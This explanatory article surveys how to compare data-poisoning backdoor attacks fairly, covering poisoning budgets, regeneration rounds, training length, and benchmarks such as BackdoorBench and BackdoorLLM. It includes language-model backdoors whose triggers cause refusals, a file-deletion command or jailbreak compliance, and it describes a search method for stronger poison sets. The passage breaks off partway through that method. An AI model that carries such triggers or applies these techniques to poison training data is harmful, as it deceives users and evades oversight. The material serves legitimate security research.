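# Fair comparison of data-poisoning backdoor attacks: poisoning budgets, regeneration of poisoned data, and training to convergence

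## How a data-poisoning backdoor works and what a comparison must hold fixed

Machine-learning models learn from examples, and the people who train them seldom produce all of those examples themselves. They scrape images and text from the web, pay crowd workers for labels, or download public collections. In a data-poisoning attack, an attacker adds or alters some of the training examples to change what the trained model does. In a backdoor attack, the model performs normally on ordinary inputs and produces the attacker's chosen output, the target behaviour, only when an input contains a trigger, which may be a visual pattern, a phrase or some other condition. The term "victim" refers to the party that trains on the poisoned data and also to the resulting model.

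Researchers have proposed many such attacks, but it is hard to say which are stronger. *BackdoorBench* is a benchmark that implements 20 of them. In it, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2024) write that differences in experimental settings have led to unfair comparisons and sometimes to false conclusions. The simplest attack illustrates where those differences can arise.

### BadNets

Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, worked first with MNIST, a standard set of small greyscale images of handwritten digits. They copied a random fraction of the training images and added one bright pixel, or a small pattern of pixels, to the bottom-right corner of each copy, which is always dark in the originals. They then gave each copy a wrong label they had chosen, added the copies to the training set and retrained an ordinary digit classifier. The classifier learned to associate the pixel with the wrong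 digit. They ran the single-pixel attack for all 90 ordered pairs of digits. Error on clean images rose by at most 0.17 percentage points, and the classifier gave the attacker's label on at least 99.91% of images with the added pixel.

Their second experiment used traffic signs, with a yellow square the size of a Post-it note as one of the triggers. The poisoned classifier labelled more than 90% of the triggered stop signs as speed-limit signs. The researchers also stuck a Post-it note on a real stop sign near their office, and the classifier made the same mistake on a photograph of it.

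The attacker in *BadNets* is a contractor who trains the network for the user and can therefore change the training procedure as well as the data. In some runs, Gu and colleagues had to change the step size and batch size to get the training error to converge. An attacker who can only add examples to someone else's dataset can't make such changes, because the victim controls the training procedure.

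The same method works on language models with little change. *Pick Your Poison* (Muhamed, Diab and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an attacker who wants a model to refuse every prompt that contains the phrase "Current year: 2024". Each poisoned example pairs a prompt containing the phrase with a stock refusal. After finetuning on these pairs mixed with clean data, the model refuses prompts that contain the phrase and answers others as usual.

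### Attack success rate and clean accuracy

Two numbers summarise the outcome. Write $f$ for the victim model, $T$ for a set of held-out test inputs, $\tau(x)$ for the input $x$ with the trigger applied, and $y_t$ for the attacker's target. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered inputs on which the model does what the attacker wants:

$$\text{ASR} = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{x \in T} \mathbb{1}\left[f(\tau(x)) = y_t\right]$$

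The symbol $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. For a language model, "equals $y_t$" becomes "exhibits the target behaviour". Clean accuracy is the ordinary test score on a set $V$ of untouched inputs with correct labels $y$:

$$\text{Clean accuracy} = \frac{1}{|V|}\sum_{(x,y) \in V} \mathbb{1}\left[f(x) = y\right]$$

An attacker needs both to be high, since a victim who tests the model on clean data will discard one that performs badly.

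CIFAR-10 is a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, with 50,000 images for training and 10,000 for testing. At a poisoning rate of 1%, an attacker controls 500 training images. The attacker might stamp a three-by-three-pixel white square in the corner of each and change its label to "airplane". The victim then trains on all 50,000 images. To measure the ASR, an evaluator sets aside the 1,000 test images of airplanes, because "airplane" is the right label for them even without a backdoor, and stamps the square on the other 9,000. If the model labels 6,678 of these as airplanes, the ASR is 6,678/9,000, or 74.2%. If the evaluator had included the real airplanes and the model had labelled 930 of them correctly, the figure would have been 7,608/10,000, or 76.1%. The attack is the same in both cases, so a comparison needs to treat real airplanes the same way for every attack.

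*Enhancing Fine-Tuning Based Backdoor Defense with Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (2023) reports an ASR of 74.20% for this patch at a 1% rate on PreAct-ResNet18, a common image classifier, with a clean accuracy of 93.12%. Wu and colleagues measured a clean accuracy of 93.65% for the same architecture without any poison. Raising the budget to 5%, or 2,500 images, increases the ASR to 89.52% and lowers clean accuracy slightly, to 92.35%.

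### What the attacker may change and know

BadNets is a dirty-label attack, meaning that the attacker changes the labels, so anyone who looks at a poisoned example may notice a frog labeled "airplane". A clean-label attack alters only the content and leaves the labels correct. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022) writes a poisoned example as $(x_i + \delta_i,\ y'_i)$, where $\delta_i$ is the change to the input. The attack is clean-label when $y'_i$ equals the original label $y_i$.

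Requiring poisoned images to keep their correct labels weakens the attack. When a frog with the trigger is labelled "airplane", the trigger is the only feature that consistently explains the label, so the model has to learn it. When the image is a real airplane with a patch in the corner, the model can fit the label while ignoring the patch. In experiments on CIFAR-10, *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023) found that a dirty-label attack at a 1.5% poisoning rate cut the model's accuracy on triggered images to 19.90%, while a clean-label attack left it at 75.58% at the same rate and 41.89% at 5%. A table that ranks both kinds of attack together at one rate may therefore reflect the labelling rule more than the quality of either method.

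Attackers also differ in what they know. A white-box attacker knows everything about the victim's model and training. Cinà and colleagues think that assuming this much knowledge is often unrealistic but useful for worst-case analysis. A black-box attacker lacks that knowledge, and usually trains a surrogate model, makes the poisoned examples against it, and relies on them also working on the victim's model.

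Grey-box attackers fall in between, but researchers define the term differently. In *Sleeper Agent* (Souri, Fowl and colleagues, 2021), it means that the surrogate and victim share an architecture but start from different random parameters. *SoK* (Abad, Tajalli and colleagues, 2023) uses it for an attacker who can modify a small part of the training data but knows nothing about the victim's model or training algorithm, which is roughly what *Sleeper Agent* calls black-box. Two papers can therefore report "grey-box" results for attackers with quite different resources. Muhamed and colleagues describe another case, the oracle-only attacker, who never sees the model's internals but learns the ASR after each complete run of finetuning and evaluation.

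### A problem on two levels

The white square in BadNets is a guess about what will work. More elaborate attacks try to compute the best change to the data, which is an optimisation problem with another nested inside it. Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues (2020), in *Dataset Security for Machine Learning*, argue that data poisoning in general has this bilevel form, and that methods that do not address the bilevel problem directly are best understood as shortcuts.

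Souri and colleagues state the version for backdoors in image classifiers. Let the training set contain $N$ examples $(x_i, y_i)$, and let $\delta_i$ be the attacker's change to the $i$-th. Let $f_\theta$ be a network with parameters $\theta$, $\ell$ the loss (a measure of how far an output is from a given label), and $S$ the distribution of images that the attacker wants the model to misclassify. As before, $\tau(x)$ is the image $x$ with the trigger applied. The attacker picks the changes $\delta$ from a permitted set $\mathcal{C}$ and solves

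$$\min_{\delta \in \mathcal{C}}\ \mathbb{E}_{x\sim S}\ \ell\big(f_{\theta(\delta)}(\tau(x)),\ y_t\big)$$

subject to

$$\theta(\delta) \in \arg\min_{\theta} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \ell\big(f_\theta(x_i+\delta_i),\ y_i\big)$$

The second line describes the victim, who trains normally and gets the parameters that best fit the altered data. The first line describes the attacker, who looks for alterations that make those parameters assign the target label to triggered images. The set $\mathcal{C}$ contains the poisoning budget. It allows at most $M$ of the $\delta_i$ to be nonzero and limits the change to any pixel, which in the CIFAR-10 experiments is at most 16/255 of the full brightness range. Cinà and colleagues add a term for the loss on clean images, so the attacker must also preserve the model's normal performance.

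Poisoned examples are hard to optimize because evaluating them requires $\theta(\delta)$, the parameters that result from training on them. Each time the attacker revises the examples, these parameters change, and the attacker must train again to obtain them. In principle, the attacker could differentiate through the entire training run to see how each pixel affects the final model, but this computation is intractable for deep networks.

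The workaround that needs the least compute is to train a surrogate on clean data, freeze it, and optimise the poisoned examples against it. But the victim trains on poisoned data, so its model ends up with different parameters. Souri and colleagues warn that poison made this way can overfit to the clean-trained surrogate. Their attack uses gradient matching, which adjusts the poisoned images so that an ordinary training step on them also serves the attacker's goal. It pauses this process several times to retrain the surrogate on the current poison. The surrogate then resembles the victim's model more closely, although the attacker still has no access to the victim's actual training run.

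A second problem is that poisoned examples interact. Two examples that are each effective alone may teach the model the same thing, while two weak ones may complement each other, so the attacker ideally has to evaluate whole sets. Muhamed and colleagues note that choosing 9 examples from 900 candidates allows about $10^{21}$ different poison sets. Testing each set requires a complete finetuning run, and a practical attacker can perhaps do a few hundred. In three backdoor settings on LLaMA-3-8B, an open language model from Meta, they held the model, clean data, trigger and poison count constant and found ASRs from 3% to 80%, depending only on which examples were in the set. The ASR from one randomly drawn poison set is therefore weak evidence of how dangerous an attack can be.

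### Three settings that can reverse a ranking

Two attacks should be compared on the same dataset and architecture. The choice of trigger also matters. *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (Schwarzschild et al., 2020), one of the field's standard benchmarks, found that giving one attack another attack's patch cut its success rate by 84 points, to 2%. The less obvious and more contentious controls are the poisoning budget, the number of regeneration rounds, and the length of the victim's training.

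Abad and colleagues found poisoning rates from 0.5% to 50% in the papers they surveyed, and they describe comparison between attacks as "far from trivial, even impossible in some cases". The choice of rate matters more because attacks do not gain equally from extra poison, as the CIFAR-10 results in *Enhancing Fine-Tuning Based Backdoor Defense with Sharpness-Aware Minimization* show. The Blended attack mixes a faint cartoon picture into the whole image, while SSBA uses a neural network to add an almost invisible pattern that differs from image to image.

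| Attack | ASR at 1% (500 images) | ASR at 5% (2,500 images) |
|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 74.20% | 89.52% |
| Blended | 73.88% | 94.82% |
| SSBA | 70.69% | 94.09% |

BadNets comes last by more than four points at a 5% poisoning rate but first at 1%. Its 1% lead over Blended is only 0.32 points, about 29 images in 9,000, and could easily be noise, especially since Wu and colleagues observe that results often vary widely when the poisoned images are randomly redrawn. Its 3.5-point lead over SSBA is somewhat more convincing. A researcher who tested only at 5% would have had no reason to suspect that the order depends on the rate.

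Regeneration rounds arise from the two-level problem. In one-shot poisoning, the attacker makes the poisoned examples only once. In a regeneration round, the attacker retrains a model on the current poisoned data and then revises the examples against it. Souri and colleagues report that retraining often raises the success of their attack by more than 20%, and with it they reach an ASR of 85.27% on CIFAR-10 with 500 poisoned images. BadNets reaches 74.20% with the same number, so without a gain of that size their attack would score below BadNets. This comparison is only illustrative, since Souri and colleagues test on images from a single class and keep the labels correct. BadNets cannot benefit from extra rounds because its trigger is a fixed white square. The risk of an unfair comparison is greater between two optimised attacks, when a researcher retrains several times for the new method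 but runs the older one with a single pass, as published.

Training length matters because models learn some triggers sooner than others. Wu and colleagues tracked the training loss on poisoned and clean images separately and found that, for most attacks, the loss on poisoned images falls much faster. BadNets was the exception, with poisoned images that were slower to learn than clean ones, even though the finished model had a high ASR. They suspect that data augmentation, which randomly alters images during training, disrupts the BadNets patch because it is so small. If so, an evaluator who stopped training early would probably rank BadNets well below Blended, but with longer training the gap could close or, at a 1% poisoning rate, even reverse slightly. Wu and colleagues plot losses rather than ASR at each stage, so it is unknown when the order would change, if it does.

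## The case for testing every attack under the same conditions

A published ASR is the joint result of an attack and the conditions under which someone ran it: the dataset, the victim's architecture, the way the victim trains and the limits on the attacker. Researchers who build benchmarks argue that ASRs from different papers therefore can't rank attacks. Write $A(a,c)$ for the ASR of attack $a$ under conditions $c$. If one paper reports $A(a_1,c_1)$ and another reports $A(a_2,c_2)$, the gap between them is

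$$A(a_1,c_1)-A(a_2,c_2)=\underbrace{A(a_1,c_1)-A(a_2,c_1)}_{\text{due to the attacks}}+\underbrace{A(a_2,c_1)-A(a_2,c_2)}_{\text{due to the conditions}}$$

The results in the two papers combine the effect of the attack with the effect of the test conditions. To separate these effects, someone has to run both attacks under the same conditions. This matters because, in the study on which much of the argument rests, changing the conditions often moved the ASR by more than 50 points.

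### Four attacks as published

In *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, published at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2021, Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues rebuilt four attacks on image classifiers. They matched the original settings as closely as they could, then changed one setting at a time.

Two of the four attacks have no trigger. The attacker wants the model to misclassify one particular photograph and does not alter that photograph at test time. In feature collision, the attacker starts from an ordinary image $x_b$, such as a frog, and solves

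$$\min_{x}\ \lVert\phi(x)-\phi(x_t)\rVert^2+\beta\,\lVert x-x_b\rVert^2$$

where $x_t$ is the target photograph, $\phi$ gives a network's internal features for an image, and $\beta$ sets the penalty for changing the frog. The result should still look like a frog but have almost the same features as the target, so a model that learns to call it a frog will call the target one too. Convex polytope uses several poisoned images and arranges their features so that the target's features are a weighted average of them.

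The other two are clean-label backdoor attacks. One, called "clean-label backdoor", distorts each image to make its normal content harder for a network to recognise, then adds a patch. The distortion makes the model more likely to rely on the patch. The other, hidden-trigger backdoor, alters images so that their features match those of patched images from the class the attacker wants misclassified. The patch itself never appears in the training data.

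The original papers had tested these attacks in very different settings, all using CIFAR-10:

| Attack | Poison count | Victim | Victim's training | Limit on pixel change | Success when reproduced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | 50 | AlexNet variant | Finetunes the whole network | Penalty only | 92% |
| Convex polytope | 5 | ResNet-18 | Finetunes the last layer on 500 images | 25.5/255 | 88% |
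| Clean-label backdoor | 500 | Narrow ResNet | Trains from scratch | 16/255 | 86% |
| Hidden-trigger backdoor | 800 | Another AlexNet variant | Finetunes the last layer | 16/255 | 69% |

The poison counts range from 5 to 800, and only one of the victim models is trained from scratch, so the last column is not a fair ranking of the attacks. Feature collision has the best result in that column and hidden-trigger backdoor the worst, but they were tested under different conditions. Even a direct comparison in the literature was uneven, because the paper that introduced convex polytope compared it with feature collision but held only convex polytope to a fixed pixel limit.

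The original tests were also small. The paper that introduced hidden-trigger backdoor ran ten trials on CIFAR-10. Each reproduced figure is the share of 100 trials that succeeded, with a randomly chosen target, starting class and copy of the trained network in each trial. The standard error is $\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)/N}$, where $\hat p$ is the observed share and $N$ is the number of trials. For hidden-trigger backdoor, this is 4.6 percentage points with 100 trials and would be about 15 with ten trials at the same success rate.

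### One change at a time

The researchers then altered each baseline in turn. All figures are success rates in percent.

| Change to the baseline | Feature collision | Convex polytope | Clean-label backdoor | Hidden-trigger backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92 | 88 | 86 | 69 |
| SGD, normalisation and augmentation | 51 | 12 | 1 | 11 |
| ResNet-18 as the victim | 4 | 88 | 80 | 18 |
| Pixel limit of 8/255 | 7 | 80 | 10 | 59 |
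| Pre-training on a different dataset | 16 | 100 | 2 | 25 |

Convex polytope's result does not change in the ResNet-18 row because its baseline already used that network. Apart from that case, nearly every change makes at least one attack much less effective and has little effect on another. Replacing the victim's architecture lowers feature collision's result by 88 points and clean-label backdoor's by only 6. The best and worst baselines differ by 23 points.

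The original tests of feature collision and convex polytope used only victims trained with Adam, an optimiser that adapts its step size to each parameter. At the time of the study, most people trained image classifiers with stochastic gradient descent (SGD) and momentum, and routinely augmented the training images with random crops and flips. The researchers conclude that SGD makes models much harder to poison. Their appendix supports this for convex polytope, whose success rate fell from 37% under Adam to 12% under SGD when both victims used augmentation and normalisation, a rescaling of pixel values. (The main text gives 19.09% for SGD.) For feature collision, the same switch raised the success rate from 42% to 51%, which could be noise, so augmentation and normalisation were probably the main reason that attack weakened.

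The pixel limit matters because some of the "clean-label" images were visibly altered. Without a hard limit, feature collision made one picture of a cat unrecognisable. At 8/255, a common limit in research on adversarial images, the attack succeeded in only 7% of trials. The ten-point fall for hidden-trigger backdoor is less certain because *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* gives that attack's baseline limit as 16/255 in one place and 8/255 in another.

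Patch size has a similar effect. The original test of hidden-trigger backdoor used an 8×8-pixel patch, about seven times the area of the 3×3 patch in the test of clean-label backdoor. The two attacks are 17 points apart at those sizes. With 3×3 patches for both, hidden-trigger backdoor's success rate drops to 20% and the gap grows to 66 points. With 5×5 patches, hidden-trigger backdoor reaches 33% and clean-label backdoor 97%. The published settings therefore hid most of the difference between the two attacks, at least when each is tested on its own victim.

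The choice of classes made less difference than one might expect. The feature collision paper had mostly turned airplanes into frogs, and the convex polytope paper had only turned frogs into ships. Feature collision succeeded in 80% of trials on its original pair and 92% on random pairs, while convex polytope succeeded in 83% and 88%. The researchers call the effect dramatic, but the five-point gap for convex polytope is about the size of its standard error. Both original pairs were harder than average, so neither paper seems to have benefited from its choice.

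### The standard benchmark

Changing one setting at a time shows how fragile the results are, but each of the four attacks still starts from a different baseline. The researchers therefore also built a benchmark that tests every attack under the same conditions. A fixed random seed determines the target and starting images for each of 100 trials, so no attack gets an easier set. No pixel may change by more than 8/255, and backdoor attacks may use any patch of 5×5 pixels.

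In one test, the victim trains from scratch on all 50,000 CIFAR-10 images, 500 of them poisoned. It uses SGD with normalisation and augmentation for 200 epochs (passes through the data), in batches of 128 images. The learning rate starts at 0.1 and falls tenfold after epochs 100 and 150. The attacker uses a ResNet-18, and the reported result is an average over ResNet-18, MobileNetV2 and VGG11 victims.

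The other tests use transfer learning, in which the victim takes a network already trained on other data and trains only its last layer. The network is first trained on CIFAR-100, a dataset similar to CIFAR-10 but with 100 classes, and the victim then trains the last layer on 2,500 CIFAR-10 images, 25 of which are poisoned. In the white-box version the victim uses the same network that the attacker has, and in the black-box version the victim uses an architecture the attacker has not seen. The benchmark fixes the size of each training set as well as the poisoning rate, because attack success at a constant 1% rate varied with dataset size.

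The researchers added two newer attacks without triggers. Bullseye polytope is a refinement of convex polytope, and Witches' Brew uses gradient matching. The CIFAR-10 results, in percent, were:

| Attack | Transfer, white-box | Transfer, black-box | From scratch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | 22.0 | 7.0 | 1.33 |
| Convex polytope | 33.0 | 7.0 | 0.67 |
| Bullseye polytope | 85.0 | 8.5 | 2.33 |
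| Witches' Brew | not tested | not tested | 26.0 |
| Clean-label backdoor | 5.0 | 6.5 | 1.00 |
| Hidden-trigger backdoor | 10.0 | 9.5 | 2.67 |

Both backdoor attacks succeeded less than 3% of the time against victims trained from scratch, which is close to no effect. A clean ResNet-18 with 95% accuracy would misclassify about 0.6% of images as the attacker's class if its errors were spread evenly over the nine wrong classes.

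The result for clean-label backdoor is more telling than the one for hidden-trigger backdoor, because clean-label backdoor was designed for training from scratch and its baseline also used 500 poisoned images. Its success rate still fell from 86% to 1%, although the benchmark gave it a larger patch. The earlier tests may explain the drop, since normalisation and augmentation alone had reduced the rate to 1%, and the tighter pixel limit alone had reduced it to 10%. The result for hidden-trigger backdoor is easier to explain, because that attack was proposed for transfer learning.

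Despite these figures, clean-label backdoors may still work against some victims trained from scratch. The later attack by Souri and colleagues, which uses repeated retraining, did far better with the same number of poisoned images, although its pixel limit was twice as large.

No attack is best overall, either. Bullseye polytope leads by 52 points in the white-box column, but when the model is trained from scratch, it succeeds in about 2% of trials and Witches' Brew in 26%. In the white-box test on CIFAR-10, convex polytope beats feature collision by 33% to 22%. In the same test on TinyImageNet, a larger collection with 200 classes, feature collision wins by 49% to 14%. Raising the budget from 25 to 250 poisoned images also reverses the CIFAR-10 result, with feature collision reaching 93% and convex polytope 49%.

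Testing attacks under the same conditions removes the part of the gap in the equation above that is due to the conditions. The part due to the attacks still depends on which conditions are used. An evaluator can fairly report that one attack beats another in a given setting, but needs results from several settings to claim that it is stronger in general, and even those results will sometimes disagree. Averaging over architectures hides one such disagreement. The project leaderboard maintained by Schwarzschild and colleagues shows that the 26% average for Witches' Brew comes from 45% on ResNet-18, 25% on MobileNetV2 and 8% on VGG11.

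### BackdoorBench

BackdoorBench applies the same idea to more attacks and adds defences. The first version, from 2022, had 8 attacks and 9 defences. The extended version has 20 attacks and 32 defences. Wu and colleagues ran 12 of these attacks against 16 of the defences, using four datasets, four architectures and poisoning rates of 0.1%, 0.5%, 1%, 5% and 10%. They report 11,492 attack-defence pairs, about three quarters of the 15,360 in a full grid.

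The benchmark sorts attacks by what the attacker controls. Twelve of the 20 only alter training data, seven also control the victim's training, and Wu and colleagues list one under both headings. In the code, an attack that only alters data produces a poisoned dataset, and the benchmark then trains a model on it in the standard way. An attack that controls training produces a finished model that contains the backdoor. This difference affects fairness because an attacker who writes the training procedure can fit the trigger and the model to each other. Some of the benchmark's charts show both kinds side by side, so a reader comparing data-poisoning attacks has to pick them out.

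A grid this large can reveal effects that a single setting would miss. For example, a higher poisoning rate generally raises the ASR when there is no defence, but can lower it when there is one. Anti-backdoor learning sets aside training examples whose loss falls unusually fast, then makes the model unlearn them. Wu and colleagues tested this defence against the label-consistent attack, their name for the clean-label backdoor. At a 5% poisoning rate, all 500 examples it set aside were clean, so the backdoor survived, whereas at 10% all 500 were poisoned.

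Architecture affected the ranking here as well. BadNets did especially well on VGG19-BN, an older design without the shortcut connections of a ResNet. The three tested attacks whose triggers vary from image to image, including SSBA, generally did worse on VGG19-BN than on the other networks. Blended's performance changed little across networks.

### Language models

The closest equivalent for language models is *BackdoorLLM* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2024; published at NeurIPS 2025). It covers eight attacks, five of which poison the finetuning data. These five differ mainly in their triggers. BadNets inserts the word "BadMagic" at a random place in the prompt, VPI begins the prompt with "Discussing OpenAI", and Sleeper begins it with "Current year: 2024". MTBA picks one of these triggers at random for each prompt, and CTBA puts all three into the same prompt.

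All five use the same training recipe. The victim is an open model, finetuned for five epochs with LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged. The learning rate peaks at 0.0002 and then decays. For the jailbreaking task, in which the trigger should make the model comply with harmful requests, the training set pairs 400 harmful requests that contain the trigger with harmful answers, and 400 harmful requests without it with safe answers. The poisoning rate is therefore 50%, far above any in the image benchmarks. This is a reasonable way to test whether a trigger can work at all, but it doesn't show how little poison an attacker needs.

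Li and colleagues did vary the poison count for three of the attacks in the jailbreaking task:

| Attack | ASR with 100 poisoned examples | With 200 | With 300 | With 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 82.71% | 86.84% | 87.25% | 87.88% |
| VPI | 81.20% | 85.90% | 87.80% | 89.47% |
| Sleeper | 85.50% | 89.75% | 92.30% | 94.85% |

BadNets leads VPI at 100 and 200 poisoned examples and trails it at 300 and 400. But the gaps are all under two points, which is only one or two answers on a test set of 120 requests. A safer conclusion is that quadrupling the number of poisoned examples raised the ASR by only 5 to 9 points, because 100 examples were already enough for most of the attack's success.

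Differences between victim models are much larger. In the refusal task, Sleeper had the lowest attack success rate of the five attacks on Llama 2 7B (54.91%) but the highest on Llama 2 13B (93.33%) under the same recipe.

The jailbreaking results also show that using the same recipe does not make ASRs comparable between victim models. BadNets scores about 90% on both Mistral-7B and the larger Llama 2. But before any poisoning, Mistral complied with 83% of the harmful requests that contained a trigger, compared with 16% for Llama. The attack therefore added about 7 points on Mistral and 75 on Llama. Li and colleagues report the ASR with and without the trigger for this reason, and any comparison of jailbreaking backdoors needs both figures for the original model as well as the poisoned one.

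Li and colleagues used the common recipe only for the data-poisoning attacks. For the other three attacks, which edit the model's weights, its internal activations or the worked examples in its prompt, they used the original code and looked for the settings that gave the best results. For the activation attack, they searched over intervention strengths separately for each model and type of prompt. A ranking across the two groups would therefore compare attacks run with a fixed recipe to attacks that were tuned individually.

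Lin, Zhou and colleagues (2025) extended the approach to diffusion models, which generate images, in *BackdoorDM*, because that field had no comprehensive benchmark. Liu, Liang and colleagues (2025) extended it for language models in *ELBA-Bench*, arguing that existing benchmarks still cover too few attacks and use incomplete metrics.

### Whom does a shared recipe favour?

The main objection to using the same conditions for every attack is that any choice of optimiser, architecture and training length will suit some attacks better than others, and an attack designed for those choices starts with an advantage. Default hyperparameters (settings chosen in advance, such as a step size or the strength of a trigger) cause a similar problem. If one attack's defaults come from a paper that used the benchmark's own dataset and network, and another's come from a quite different setting, the second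 attack may do worse only because nobody adjusted its hyperparameters for the benchmark.

In the 2022 version of BackdoorBench, Wu and colleagues trained every victim without augmentation or other refinements, to avoid obscuring the effect of the attacks. Under this recipe, EfficientNet-B3, a widely used network, reached a clean accuracy of only 64.69% on CIFAR-10, and four of the eight attacks, including BadNets, failed to plant a backdoor in it. These failures are hard to interpret, because few victims would deploy such a poor classifier. The extended version of the benchmark dropped EfficientNet-B3.

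Wu and colleagues left out methods with many steps and hyperparameters because they were hard to reproduce. That is understandable, but excluding them removes the attacks that default settings would weaken most, which makes a shared recipe look fairer than it is. The attack by Souri and colleagues is not among the 20 they implemented.

A data-poisoning attacker does not choose the victim's optimiser, architecture or augmentation. If an attack works only when the victim trains with Adam and without image flipping, that is a weakness of the attack. A benchmark ought to expose this weakness, which tuning the victim's training to suit the attack would hide.

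This has happened in federated learning, where many participants train a shared model on their own data and a server combines their updates. Lachnit and Karame (2025), in *On Hyperparameters and Backdoor-Resistance in Horizontal Federated Learning*, examined a strong attack called A3FL. In its published experiments, the honest participants' learning rate dropped sharply just as the attack began. When Lachnit and Karame used a constant rate instead, the backdoor's accuracy after the attack fell by about 42%, and the time it stayed above 50% accuracy fell by up to 79%. Accuracy on the normal task also fell, by up to 9.7%. Unlike a pure data-poisoning attacker, the attackers in this setting control their own training, but they did not control the honest participants' learning rate.

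The objection is stronger for settings that the attacker does control. Benchmark builders respond by fixing the limits and leaving the method open. Entrants to the leaderboard of Schwarzschild and colleagues can already tune their attack however they like, as long as the poisoned images respect the limits. They submit 100 sets of finished images, which they must publish so that others can check the results.

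The limits have to be set before tuning, because much of what looks like tuning is a larger budget. When Wu and colleagues tested how sensitive attacks are to their hyperparameters, they mostly varied the strength of the trigger, such as the size of the BadNets patch or how strongly Blended mixes its picture into the image. Stronger triggers generally worked better. A researcher who tunes BadNets by enlarging the patch also makes it more visible, so a comparison with an attack that kept its original trigger would unfairly favor BadNets.

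Within fixed limits, a researcher can either run every attack with its defaults or give every attack the same amount of tuning. Tuning only the new method distorts the comparison. In a 2025 review of 183 papers on backdoor defences, Abad and colleagues list biased hyperparameter selection among the main gaps in how that field evaluates its methods.

Tuning every attack equally takes a lot of compute. In the CIFAR-10 from-scratch test, evaluating one attack takes 300 training runs because it requires 100 trials on each of three architectures. Fully testing ten settings would take 3,000 runs per attack, or 18,000 for the six attacks in the benchmark. Running only ten trials per setting on each architecture would need a tenth as many runs, but at a success rate of 50% the standard error for each architecture would be about 16 percentage points, too large to tell most settings apart.

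Tuning also inflates the result unless the researcher sets aside fresh trials for the final test. Suppose that ten settings of an attack are equally good, with a true success rate of 50%, and that the researcher tries each in 100 trials. By chance, the best of the ten results will on average be nearly 8 points too high. The inflation is larger for attacks with more settings to try. The same can happen on the leaderboard, since its 100 trials are public and an entrant can keep adjusting an attack until it does well on them.

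Giving every attack "the same amount of tuning" could mean trying the same number of settings or using the same computing time. Once the patch is fixed, BadNets has almost nothing left to adjust, and making its poisoned images takes seconds. For an attack that optimises every image, researchers must choose a step size, a number of steps and a surrogate model, so ten tries may leave it well short of its best performance.

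## The case for comparing each attack at its strongest

Someone deciding whether to train on data from strangers needs to know how much a capable attacker could achieve with, say, nine poisoned examples. Comparing attacks under a shared recipe shows only how they perform when nobody adapts them to the situation. An attacker who can test many versions of an attack in private will release only the best one, so the average version is a poor guide to the danger, and a defence that stops it may fail against the best. On this view, a fair comparison fixes the poisoning budget and lets each attack do as well as it can within that budget.

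Evaluations of language-model backdoors usually fix the trigger, the target behaviour and the poison count, and choose at random which examples to poison. Muhamed and colleagues show that this random choice can greatly understate an attack's strength. At full scale, their refusal backdoor uses nine poisoned examples alongside 900 clean ones. Random sets of nine gave an average attack success rate (ASR) of 20%, and the best of ten random sets reached 29%. The best set they found reached 80% with the same model, clean data, trigger and poison count. Sets picked purely by the scores of one common selection method did worse than random ones, at 3% to 6%.

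### The search problem

Suppose the attacker has a pool $\mathcal{P}$ of candidates, such as 900 ordinary instructions. Each becomes a poisoned example once the attacker adds the trigger and swaps in the target response. Let $k$ be the poison count, and let $R(S)$ be the ASR of a victim trained on the clean data plus the poison set $S$. The best possible set is

$$S^{*} = \underset{S \subseteq \mathcal{P},\ |S| = k}{\arg\max}\ R(S)$$

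Measuring $R(S)$ takes one complete run of finetuning and testing, which Muhamed and colleagues call an oracle query. They allow the attacker at most $B$ queries. This oracle budget limits how many poison sets the attacker can try before choosing one, while $k$ limits what goes into the training data. If a paper reports only $k$, readers can't tell how extensively the attacker searched.

Testing all of the roughly $10^{21}$ sets of nine is infeasible, because one full-scale query takes about 40 minutes on a fast GPU. The researchers also built a smaller version of the task, with sets of four and queries that take three minutes each, but testing all 27 billion sets on one GPU would still take about 155,000 years.

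They tested three backdoors in LLaMA-3-8B. The refusal setting is the "Current year: 2024" backdoor described earlier. In the command setting, the same phrase makes the model answer with a command for deleting files. In the compliance setting, a passphrase makes it agree to harmful requests. The smaller versions use four poisoned examples for refusal, five for command and two for compliance, with 100 or 200 clean examples.

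### Why strong examples can make a weak set

The obvious shortcut is to score each candidate separately and take the top $k$. Influence methods do this by using the model's gradients to estimate how much one extra example would raise the ASR. To see what this leaves out, split the ASR of a set into separate contributions:

$$R(S) = c + \sum_{i \in S} a_i + \sum_{\{i,j\} \subseteq S} b_{ij} + \text{effects of larger groups}$$

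Here $c$ is a constant, $a_i$ is the effect of example $i$ alone, and $b_{ij}$ is the extra effect of having $i$ and $j$ together. Adding up individual scores keeps the $a_i$ terms and drops the rest. Two examples are redundant if $b_{ij}$ is negative and complementary if it is positive. Suppose two strong examples each add 20 points alone but overlap by 15, while two weaker ones each add 15 points alone and gain another 10 together. The strong pair adds 25 points and the weak pair adds 40, yet a ranking of individual examples picks the strong pair.

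The refusal experiments show that poisoned examples can be redundant. Four copies of the best single example produced an ASR of 0%, while the four individually best examples reached 49%. A set built by testing every possible addition at each step and keeping the best one had an ASR of 0% with two examples, 33% with three and 76% with four. Its instructions covered unrelated topics: the planet Earth, *Romeo and Juliet*, a proverb and a recent news event.

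Influence methods also estimate the effects of individual examples poorly. In the compliance setting, the ranking from TRAK, a widely used influence method, correlated slightly negatively (−0.17) with the measured effects. Optimising such a score more aggressively can weaken the attack. When Muhamed and colleagues enlarged the pool from 900 to 50,000 candidates on a small model, SmolLM-360M, the sets TRAK selected had higher scores, but their ASR fell from 36% to 16%.

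### Propose, score, audit, refine

SAILS, the method that Muhamed and colleagues propose, learns to predict the effect of whole sets. It starts with oracle queries on 500 random sets. A small language model, the scorer, then learns to predict the results from the text of the examples. After that, the search repeats four steps:

1. Propose 500,000 candidate sets, for example by drawing them at random from the pool.
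2. Score all of them, which takes about five minutes.
3. Audit ten sets with real oracle queries. Eight are the ones with the best predictions and two are random.
4. Refine the scorer by retraining it with the new results included.

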